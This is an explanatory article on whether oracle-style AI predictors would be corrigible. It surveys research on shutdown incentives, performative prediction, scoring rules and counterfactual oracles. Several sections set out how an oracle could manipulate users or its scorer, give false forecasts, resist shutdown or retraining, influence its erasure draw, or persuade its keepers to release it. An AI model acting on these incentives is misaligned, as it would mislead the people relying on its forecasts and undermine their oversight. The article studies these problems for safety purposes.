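# Corrigibility of oracle-style prediction systems

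## What an oracle is and what corrigibility asks of one

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is through its answers to questions. People decide what to do with those answers. Most work on oracles concerns predictors, which answer by forecasting what will happen, such as what a share's price will be in three months. A corrigible system does not resist shutdown and correction by authorised people, and ideally supports them. The question is whether a very capable oracle would let its operators stop it, retrain it or change how they score it, or whether it would have reasons to use its answers to prevent that.

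Here, a system has a "reason" to do something when doing it would raise the score or utility that the system maximises. It can have such a reason without fearing death or loving power. Most of the evidence on the question is theoretical, but there are a few small experiments and some findings on trained language models.

### Why build a machine that only answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the entry *Oracle AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* and found that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares the oracle with two kinds of superintelligent system that are more worrying: a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign",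 which acts on its own goals.

The companion paper gives three arguments for preferring the oracle. First, a system with no manipulators and no access to a factory has far fewer ways to escape its operators' control, and engineers understand concrete walls well. Second, a safe oracle should be strictly easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want to put different values into an AI that acts for itself, but they could all agree on what a safe oracle does: it stays in its box and answers accurately. (This agreement is slightly incomplete, because accuracy alone does not determine which of several self-fulfilling forecasts an oracle should give.) Third, operators can add further checks. For example, they could ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then randomly select a thousand of the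 oracle's answers and check them exhaustively. This would give a decent estimate of how far to trust the rest, as long as the oracle cannot tell in advance which answers they will select.

AI forecasting systems, at least, already exist. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that on September 5, 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest does not test forecasts over years. In a separate tournament in spring 2026, Metaculus found that its team of ten professional forecasters still did slightly better than a team of the best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

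### What confinement leaves open

Confining an oracle cannot block its answers, because its purpose is to give them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume perfect confinement and point out that the system still affects the world through what it tells people. It might bribe or blackmail its controllers, feign benevolence, or give seemingly harmless answers that gradually push events towards its own release. Restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow an attempt at persuasion, but even a "yes" can still influence what people do.

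The companion paper adds a danger that doesn't require persuasion. An oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does, even though the off switch works.

These early papers offer little evidence of how easily human gatekeepers would give way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played the part of a boxed AI against people who stood to gain $10 by keeping him in, and he persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. The games show that a gatekeeper can yield to argument alone, but not how persuasive a machine would be or whether it would try to get out.

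Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the measurement problem by assuming the worst. In their starting model, the oracle makes a single decision by picking one output from a list. Most of the outputs simply end the episode, but at least one, which they call *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release and earns the largest possible reward. Any competent reward-maximiser chooses *e*. This follows directly from the assumptions, so the model is not evidence that real predictors would try to escape. It is useful as a stress test, because a design that stays safe when the oracle has unlimited intelligence and a goal of getting out should also stay safe in milder cases. Whether a system scored only on accuracy would gain anything by getting out is a separate question that needs more argument.

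### The conditions for corrigibility

The technical definition of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper starts with an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. Such an agent usually gets more *U* if it stays on and keeps maximising *U*, so by default it has a reason to resist shutdown and to stop anyone from replacing *U*. This is true even if the agent learns that its programmers made a mistake when they wrote *U*, because it still uses *U* to evaluate the corrected goal.

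A corrigible agent, on their definition, meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself, and it creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

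Soares and colleagues then tried to satisfy a smaller version of this, for an agent with a single shutdown button, and found that simple ways of assigning utility give the agent a reason either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 2 if somebody presses the button, and that the odds are even. Its average is 6. If it can deceive the programmers so that nobody presses the button, and doing so loses it 1 unit, it gets 9, so it has a reason to deceive them. Now raise the utility of shutdown from 2 to 20. The average becomes 15, but an agent that makes sure somebody presses the button gets 20, so it has a reason to alarm people into pressing it. Making the two utilities equal, an approach that researchers call utility indifference, removes both incentives in the simple case, but Soares and colleagues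 knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

Soares and colleagues were also unimpressed by the most obvious fix, a penalty for deception. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for ways to do so that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. The researchers would rather have a system that never looks for such ways, and they object to blocking individual channels of bad behaviour one by one for the same reason.

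This matters for oracles because a box is a restraint of that kind. A securely boxed oracle that would resist correction if it could is contained but not corrigible. Confinement may well still be worth having, but corrigibility concerns what the oracle has reason to write in its answers once it is confined.

Later authors have changed the definition's wording more than its substance. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take corrigibility to mean following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The second condition matters most for an oracle, because all an oracle can do is influence people through what they read. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, judges that earlier proposals only partly satisfy the 2015 requirements and offers a scheme for assistants that act. The scheme gives deference to humans, access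 to the off switch and truthfulness separate utility functions, each of which takes priority over the task.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can respect the off switch and still do harm on average, or do good on average while violating the shutdown conditions. An oracle could therefore be fully corrigible and still give terrible advice. Corrigibility gives people a chance to notice and fix the problem, but whether that happens also depends on them. In Carey and Everitt's framework, as Nayebi restates it, the guarantee of net benefit requires a vigilant human, one who orders a shutdown whenever the available information makes stopping look better than continuing. Much of that information may come from the oracle that the human is supposed to judge.

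### Five tests for a predictor

Soares and colleagues wrote about agents in general, which may have many ways of acting. For a system that only makes predictions, their conditions reduce to five tests.

1. It does not resist shutdown. An oracle could resist only through what it writes, for instance by forecasting a disaster that nothing except its own continued operation would avert. The awkward part is that such a forecast might be true.

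2. It does not resist retraining or a changed scoring rule. The scoring rule is the nearest thing a predictor has to a utility function, so the argument about protecting *U* applies here if it applies anywhere. This is worth testing apart from shutdown: a system might have no stake in whether it keeps running, and still have a reason to favour answers that keep its present way of earning points.

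3. It does not manipulate its users or its scorer. The scorer is the person or program that compares the answer with what happened. If an oracle can influence the records that the scorer consults, it can earn full marks for a false forecast. A forecast written to frighten people into pressing the off switch fails this test as well.

4. It keeps the correction mechanism working, or reports faults in it. For an oracle the mechanism includes the off switch, the scorer and whatever process retrains the system. An oracle has no tools for repairs. It can report a fault only if somebody asks, or if the format of its answers leaves room for a warning that nobody asked for.

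5. Systems that people build from its answers inherit these properties. An oracle constructs nothing, but its users may ask for a design and then construct it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. If the answer is the code of another AI system, that system has to pass the first four tests in its own right.

### Having no reason to resist, and being disposed to help

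Corrigibility can refer to two rather different ideas. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the word for agents with no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. Soares and colleagues ask for this too, but add that the system should ideally have an incentive to help its programmers find and fix its bugs. They would like a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but they admitted in 2015 that they were not close to formalising this.

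If the wire from the off switch comes loose, a system with no reason to resist shutdown will not have loosened it and will do nothing to keep it loose, but it also has no reason to report the fault. The fourth test therefore requires more than an absence of bad reasons, and a design that does well on shutdown and retraining can still fall short on it.

Oracle designs mostly aim at the first idea. They try to score the oracle so that it gains nothing by interfering, and they leave correction to the humans. This aim is modest but has some merit, because a system disposed to help with its own correction needs a goal that concerns what its operators intend and whether they succeed, and such a goal probably gives it a stake in how the world turns out. Many oracle designs work by removing such stakes, so it isn't obvious that one system can have both properties.

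### How a predictor earns its score

Leaving an oracle with no reason to interfere requires checking whether its score gives it one. Designers usually want a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting its true belief. The standard example is the squared-error score −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the quantity being predicted and *o* is the reported number. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this score for their oracles.

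Take a yes-or-no event, with *F* equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and a forecaster that believes the chance is 70%. These are its prospects under four possible reports:

| Reported chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score, given a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
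| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The honest report has the highest expected score. An exaggerated report gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. The same holds for any belief *p*, because the expected score is −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*o* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the second is a penalty that is zero when *o* equals *p*. Many other scoring rules also reward honesty. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* yields a proper scoring rule, *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), and that choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the squared error, apart from a term in *F*² that the report cannot influence.

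All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. If people read the forecast and act on it, *p* can change with *o*, so the forecaster can influence the first term and the proof that honesty maximises the score no longer holds.

It matters which outcomes count towards an oracle's score. A factual oracle is scored on what happens after people read its answer. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It is scored only in erasure events, which are randomly chosen cases where an automatic system scores the answer and nobody sees it.

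## How rewarding accuracy gives a predictor reasons to influence events

Suppose a government asks a factual oracle how likely a petrol shortage is next week, and publishes the answer. The higher the probability, the more drivers fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. A week later, the scorer compares the answer with what happened. The answer therefore affects the oracle's score both through that comparison and through its influence on whether there is a shortage.

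Social scientists argued about predictions that influence events long before anyone proposed oracles. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions were impossible. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, responded by proving that they can exist. The central object is the reaction function *f*(*p*), the probability of the event once the oracle has announced *p*. A prediction is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still correct after people have read it.

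If *f* is continuous, so that a small change in the announcement never makes the probability jump, at least one self-consistent answer exists. If the probability does jump, there may be none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always works and cases always multiply without it, every forecast above 50% leads to few cases and every other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct.

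### A false answer with a better score

Suppose the petrol market reacts to an oracle's forecast, so that reporting a probability *p* for an event makes its actual probability *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.4*p* (the numbers are made up). An honest oracle would report the self-consistent answer, 1/3, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3.

Now take the squared-error score from the previous section without its minus sign, so that it is a loss and lower is better. With *f*(*p*) in place of a fixed belief, the expected loss of announcing *p* is

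(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The two parts are still the error in the forecast and the variance of the event, but both now depend on *p*. The expression simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*p*².

| Announced chance | True chance once announced | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
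| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The best-scoring report is 0, even though the shortage then has a 20% chance of happening. Reporting 0 adds 0.04 in error, but it calms the drivers, which makes the shortage less likely and reduces the variance by 0.062.

This lie prevents some shortages, but it could harm a hospital that believed it and kept no reserve fuel. It also makes a shortage less likely only because of the numbers in this example. If drivers are more nervous and *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p*, the honest answer is about 67% and the best-scoring answer is 100%. The oracle then announces that a shortage is certain, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%.

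### How large the distortion can be

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which no other report ties with the honest one) fails the way this example does for some reaction functions. It can fail even when *f* has a slope below 1, so that the world damps the forecast's influence, and when there is exactly one self-consistent answer. They also showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1.

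If the predictor shades its forecast away from the honest answer by a small amount *d*, the error term grows in proportion to *d*², but the shading also shifts the probability of the event, which changes the variance in proportion to *d*. For a small enough *d* in the right direction, the reduction in variance is larger than the added error. The exceptions are a slope of zero, where the forecast has no influence, and an honest answer of exactly 50%, where the variance is at its peak and a slight shift barely changes it.

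Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how far the best report can be from the true probability. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, this error is at most the steepest slope of *f* times the report's distance from 50%, and so at most half the steepest slope. In the petrol example, the slope is 0.4 and the report is wrong by 0.2, which equals the limit. If the steepest slope is below 1, dividing the limit by one minus that slope gives an upper limit on the report's distance from the self-consistent answer. The petrol example also reaches this second limit, which is 1/3.

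The distortion is therefore small when the oracle's answers have little influence on what it forecasts, however intelligent the oracle is. A forecast of the next eclipse, for example, isn't distorted in this way because it can't affect the eclipse. The size of the distortion also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to whatever happened. Under this rule, the gap between the report and the true chance is at most about 0.22 times the slope. In the original petrol market, the best report becomes about 18% when the true chance is about 27%, which is still false, though less so than before.

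For questions with more than two answers, the evidence comes from a toy simulation. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear reaction functions over five outcomes and found the best report for 948 of them. These reports were on average 0.10 from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. The distance was usually far below their upper bound. Real reactions to forecasts may be nothing like these random functions, so the result shows only that the effect needn't be negligible.

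Some scoring rules can reduce the problem for yes-or-no events. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with such events and audits. Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for yes-or-no events, designers who know an upper limit on the slope of *f* can make the error as small as they like. However, the stakes must then vary exponentially across the range of probabilities. A human expert might stand to lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 67% and a few cents for the same mistake near 50%, and a model trained with such a rule might predict much worse in one region than in the other. With three outcomes, some error remains under every proper scoring rule, and when influence is weak, that error shrinks no faster than the influence does.

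### The pull towards predictable outcomes

The variance term *f*(1 − *f*) is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and largest at 50%. An oracle that maximises its score therefore gains from anything that makes the outcome more certain, regardless of which outcome it is.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI puts the probability of a run at *p*, the actual probability becomes *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both of the others. The loss doesn't account for the bank's interests, so an oracle limited to these honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer a fairly safe bank to a nearly doomed one. If it may also give false forecasts, it minimizes its expected loss by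 announcing that a run is certain. Depositors then make the run happen about 95% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.081 for announcing that there will be no run.

An oracle can also improve its accuracy score by steering people away from whatever is hard to predict. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster that predicts traffic jams poorly on Route A and well on Route B. If it falsely forecasts a severe jam on Route A, drivers take Route B, where its forecasts are accurate. Since nobody drives on Route A, nobody discovers that the forecast was wrong.

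They also give a numerical version, adapted from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker will take whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. Honest forecasts lead her to the better action, and the oracle's expected loss is 0.25. If the oracle gives the better action a chance of only 20%, she takes the worse one and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. An oracle could gain from misreporting in the same way if operators asked for the chance of a serious error with and without retraining and then acted on the comparison, because the scorer could check only the forecast for the option they chose.

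These cases do not require a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never produce a forecast that comes true.

In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a true prediction could be arbitrarily bad for the people who asked for it, because the requirement that it be correct once announced doesn't limit how badly things go. He argues that it is reasonable to expect the world with the prediction to resemble the world without it only if the prediction leaves people's behaviour mostly unchanged. A predictor can't act directly, but a strange enough prediction might lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered, and so bring about an outcome in what he calls an exotic corner of the possibilities.

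Whether a real predictor would find such exotic predictions depends on its ability to search for them and on how self-confirming they are compared with mundane ones. Armstrong thinks the second is very hard to judge. The argument therefore shows that a safeguard is missing, but not how likely disaster is. Perdomo (2025) proves a milder conclusion in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

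### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in ordinary statistical models. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called such predictions performative and distinguished two standards for the models that make them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data produced by using this one.

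In one of their examples, a forecast of ½ + *θ* makes the true chance ½ + *μ* + *εθ*. The stable choice of *θ* is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal choice is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). With *μ* and *ε* both at 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance, while the optimal forecast is 83% and the true chance is then 77%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single forecast under a strictly proper score, stability is equivalent to self-consistency. In the original petrol market, the stable answer is therefore 1/3 and the optimal answer is 0.

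How people train a system determines which of the two it reaches. Suppose the operators repeatedly refit the petrol forecaster to the frequency of shortages under its latest announcement. It first announces 0%, shortages occur 20% of the time, and so it announces 20%. Shortages then occur 28% of the time, and its next announcements are 28%, 31.2% and 32.5%, approaching 1/3. Each refit treats the outcomes as fixed, so the procedure never favours an announcement for making shortages easier to predict.

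Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes at a rate of at most *β* as the model or the data change.
- The loss is strongly convex: it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount *γ*.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model: their sensitivity *ε* is below *γ*/*β*.

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. When retraining does converge, and the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data, weak influence also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one.

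Later work on the theory keeps these conditions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three fails. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) covers several predictors that influence shared data and retrain together, and relies on a matching convergence result.

For oracles the attraction of retraining is that it can produce honest answers without any preference about how the event turns out. It doesn't guarantee good ones. In the bank example, retraining from any starting point below 60% ends at 10%, and from any point above 60% it ends at 90%, so the bank's fate depends on where the operators happened to start. (How to choose deliberately among self-consistent answers is the subject of a later section.)

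The honest result also depends on details a developer might overlook. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes holds each outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast, and so tends towards self-consistent answers. Policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning adjust the forecast according to the score that follows from announcing it, and so tend towards the highest-scoring answer, which is usually false. A search over learning algorithms that keeps the one with the highest accumulated score also tends towards that answer, even if each algorithm uses ordinary gradient training. These results describe what training rewards, and a model may still pursue something else when it meets new questions.

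### Rewarding only the error

Since the variance term causes the problem, one possible fix is to stop scoring it. Boeken and colleagues first prove that the usual scoring rules don't in general reward correct forecasts, even when the forecasts are conditional, such as the number of Covid-19 cases with distancing and without it. Making the forecasts conditional helps because a correct answer then exists, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing.

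One proposed remedy is to score the forecaster by the utility the user gets after acting on the forecast, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the proposal's model, this aligns the forecaster with the user, but it requires a utility function that captures what the user cares about. It also rewards an oracle for bringing about outcomes the user prefers, and oracle designers mostly try to avoid rewarding influence over outcomes.

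Their other remedy estimates the error and leaves out the variance. Suppose the oracle announces *p*, the same situation then occurs *n* times, and the event happens in a fraction *q* of them. The penalty is (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1). The subtracted term corrects for the random scatter in *q*, so the average penalty equals the squared error alone. In the petrol market, only an announcement of 1/3 brings the average penalty to zero. In the newspaper example, 10%, 60% and 90% would all do equally well, so the oracle would gain nothing by favouring a bank run over calm. But the method needs at least two outcomes under the same announcement, and preferably many more for a reliable estimate. That is realistic for loan applicants but not for a war or an election, which has only one outcome.

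Heitzig disagrees with the aim of removing an oracle's influence. He argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, and that the danger lies in the system's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers. He thinks hidden goals could emerge from that freedom, including a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. He seems right about what users want. But in the petrol market there is only one self-consistent answer and the oracle still does better by lying, so removing the choice among self-consistent answers helps only if something else already keeps the oracle honest.

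### From the event to the off switch

In the cases so far, the oracle influences only the event it is asked about. Its own shutdown affects its score on a single question only when the shutdown affects that event, for instance if the question is whether the operators will retrain the system by March. If the system instead maximises the sum of its scores over time, today's answer can also affect the total by changing whether there are later answers, who scores them, and what they are about.

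Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which forecast scores best on a single question, but it can change whether an oracle has a reason to avoid shutdown or to seek it. Suppose the oracle expects to answer 100 more questions with an average loss of 0.2. If the reward for each answer is 1 minus the loss, the oracle would lose 80 points by being switched off, while one false answer would lower its score by at most 1 point. It therefore has a strong reason to write whatever keeps it running. If the reward is instead minus the loss, the oracle would lose 20 points by answering those questions and none by being shut down, so it has a reason to frighten people into switching it off. Soares and colleagues found the same difficulty with the shutdown button. A reward of 0.2 minus the loss would balance the two incentives, but only if future questions are exactly as hard as expected.

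The oracle could also raise its total score by giving answers that lead users towards easier questions, such as those about astronomy rather than elections. The expected loss is near zero for a forecast of an eclipse and 0.25 for an honest forecast of a coin toss. Whether the oracle gains from being retrained depends on whose scores it counts. If it counts its successor's scores as its own, it gains from a correction that makes the successor more accurate. If it counts only the scores of its present version, it loses the points it would have scored later when it is replaced, assuming that answers score positive points.

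Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, treats influence on the predicted event and influence on the system's correction as one formal problem. He writes *b* for whatever the designers don't want the system to use to improve its score. For an oracle, *b* is people reading the prediction. For an AI that acts in the world, *b* might be the state of a corrigibility button or the process by which the AI learns its reward function.

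All of these reasons assume that the system chooses its answers for their effect on its score. Scoring a system on accuracy doesn't by itself make it do this. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect that most oracles will have a motive to gain control by manipulating their users, but a predictor has no such motive if it reports what its model of the world shows without comparing the consequences of different reports. A later section covers the empirical question of whether trained models behave this way.

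The assumption also has two parts, and the first can hold without the second. To prefer the false 0 in the petrol market, a system must take account of how people will react to its answer. To have a general reason to influence whether it is switched off, it must also count the scores of later answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes a predictor that is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. Such a predictor has no reason to influence how many questions it will answer. But myopia alone doesn't rule out the false petrol forecast, because 0 is the best-scoring answer even if the oracle never answers another question.

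## Hiding or restricting the answer to remove those reasons

An oracle gains from influencing events because people read its answer before it is scored. Designers could remove this incentive by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. Or they could let people read every answer but give the oracle so few to choose from that it can't express anything dangerous. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) turned these ideas into two designs, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, which he and O'Rourke revised in 2018.

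### A secret key in place of a persuasive argument

Both designs have to withstand the worst-case oracle from the first section, which earns its largest reward by getting itself released. Nobody knows what argument would persuade a person to release an oracle, although a longer one probably has a better chance. Armstrong therefore borrows a set-up from cryptography. Alice questions the oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every message Alice receives. Eve wants a secret key whose length Alice doesn't know, and the oracle gets its maximum reward if Eve learns the key. The key stands for the persuasive argument, and Eve stands for Alice after she has read it.

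Alice chooses what the oracle's reward depends on, and she can run automatic tests on an answer before deciding whether to receive it. Both designs depend most on the assumption that the oracle gives one answer per episode and cares only about its reward within that episode.

### The counterfactual oracle

Alice's question takes the form of a quantity *F* whose value will become known later. An episode has four steps:

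1. The oracle produces an answer *o*, which stays inside the box.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event *E* occurs. Its probability is low.
3. If *E* does not occur, the oracle immediately receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then does Alice see *o*, and Eve with her.
4. If *E* occurs, nobody ever sees *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits until *F* is known, looks up the value in a source that Alice specified beforehand, and pays the oracle the score *S*(*F*, *o*).

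The order of events in step 3 protects Alice. An answer might contain the key, but the oracle's reward is already fixed at 0 by the time Eve reads the answer.

The reward is *R* = *I*<sub>E</sub>·*S*(*F*, *o*), where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure event *E* occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for announcing *o* is therefore P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) given *E*]. Nobody reads *o* in an erasure event, so *o* cannot affect *F* there, and E(*F* given *E* and *o*) is the same for every *o*. This restores the condition under which a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. The best answer is *o* = E(*F* given *E*), the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

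The score can be any member of the family from the first section, *S*<sub>g</sub>(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). If the true expectation is *p*, the expected score is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve *g* at *o*. Because *g* is strictly convex, this tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*, so the oracle gets the highest expected score, *g*(*p*), by choosing *o* = *p*.

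Suppose that in the petrol market example, the chance of a shortage is 20% if there is no forecast. With squared error and a 1% chance of erasure, the expected reward is −0.0016 for announcing 20% and −0.0020 for announcing 0, so the lie that earned the factual oracle the highest reward is now worse than the truth. But when Alice reads "20%" and publishes it, drivers react and the chance rises to 28%. Her oracle was correct about what would happen without a forecast, but not about what happens once she publishes one. A later section discusses this objection.

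The derivation also requires that the answer not affect the probability of erasure. Squared error gives the oracle a negative reward when *E* occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so the oracle would do better if erasures never happened. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, it would prefer to have every answer erased. Under either score, an oracle that could influence the random draw would have a reason to do so, much as the agent with a shutdown button had a reason to influence the button.

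### What Alice can ask

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. Alice can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, all multiplied by the same *I*<sub>E</sub>. She can also ask which value a variable *X* is most likely to take, and how probable that value is. The oracle names a value *x* and a probability *o*, and the scorer applies *S*<sub>g</sub> to the event that *X* equals *x*, with a *g* that is increasing as well as convex. If the oracle reports the true probability *p* of *x*, its expected score is *g*(*p*), so it does best by naming the most probable value.

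Plain squared error fails in this last case. It differs from *S*<sub>g</sub> by the *F*² term, which is harmless only while the question is fixed. Once the oracle also chooses *x*, it can influence that term. It could get a perfect score with a useless answer by naming a value that *X* will certainly not take and announcing a probability of 0.

Alice's behavior after an erasure also matters, because the oracle forecasts what happens when its answer is erased. If she responds to each erasure by asking the same question again, she can read the second answer and act on it, so the world "without the answer" contains the answer. Armstrong tells her to wait until the question has resolved and the oracle has its reward before she asks again. One could instead have the oracle assume that all its later answers will be erased too. But with a 1% chance of erasure, three erasures in a row happen once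 in a million times, and the forecasts would describe a world in which Alice grows increasingly frustrated.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tested the design on 26 fictional companies, named A to Z. Each company's profit followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average profit fell from 23 for A to −2 for Z. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It forecast the profit of a randomly chosen company and learned only from erased episodes. Whenever Alice read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast.

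Suppose that a company would have made 6. The oracle forecasts 6, Alice reads this, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast was correct for the erased world and is wrong by 1.8 in the real one. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. (Armstrong writes that the oracle can never predict a non-zero profit correctly once people know its prediction. This is true of an oracle that reports the erased-world profit, but not of one that looks for a self-consistent answer.)

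As training went on, the error fell in erased episodes, but in episodes where Alice read the forecast, it never fell below a certain minimum. The set-up implies that this minimum should be a squared error of about 15.5. When a well-trained oracle announces a company's average profit *m*, the profit then averages 1.3*m*, so the forecast misses by 0.3*m* on average. The average of (0.3*m*)² over the 26 companies is about 15.0, and random variation in profits adds 0.49. In erased episodes, the squared error can fall to 1, which is just the random variation.

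The experiment confirms that a network trained only on erased cases learns the erased-world answer, and shows how far that answer can be from what actually happens. It doesn't test safety, because a network this small can't plan a manipulation.

### The design against the five tests

The derivation shows which answer earns the most reward. We can only infer from that result how the counterfactual oracle does on the five tests of corrigibility from the first section.

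The oracle has no incentive to use its forecasts to influence whether it is shut down. A forecast that would frighten Alice into keeping the oracle on, or into turning it off, gets no score if she reads it and can't affect her if she doesn't. In an erasure event, the oracle might lose its score if somebody turned off the scorer while the question was pending, but it can't prevent this through an answer that nobody sees.

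Retraining happens after the episode ends, so an oracle whose objective covers only the episode has no incentive to influence it. Even if Alice asks whether the operators will replace the system by March, changing their minds would not advance that objective. The oracle forecasts what they would do without seeing its forecast.

Both results assume that the oracle ignores later episodes. Suppose instead that a counterfactual oracle adds up its rewards over time, like the factual oracle in the previous section, which stood to gain 80 points from 100 more questions and to lose at most 1 point by giving a false answer. With a 1% chance of erasure, its expected gain from those 100 questions falls to 0.8 points. But its expected loss from the false answer also falls, to at most 0.01 points, because the scorer marks only one answer in a hundred. The expected gain is still about 80 times the expected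 loss, so hiding the answers gives almost no protection against an oracle that plans across episodes.

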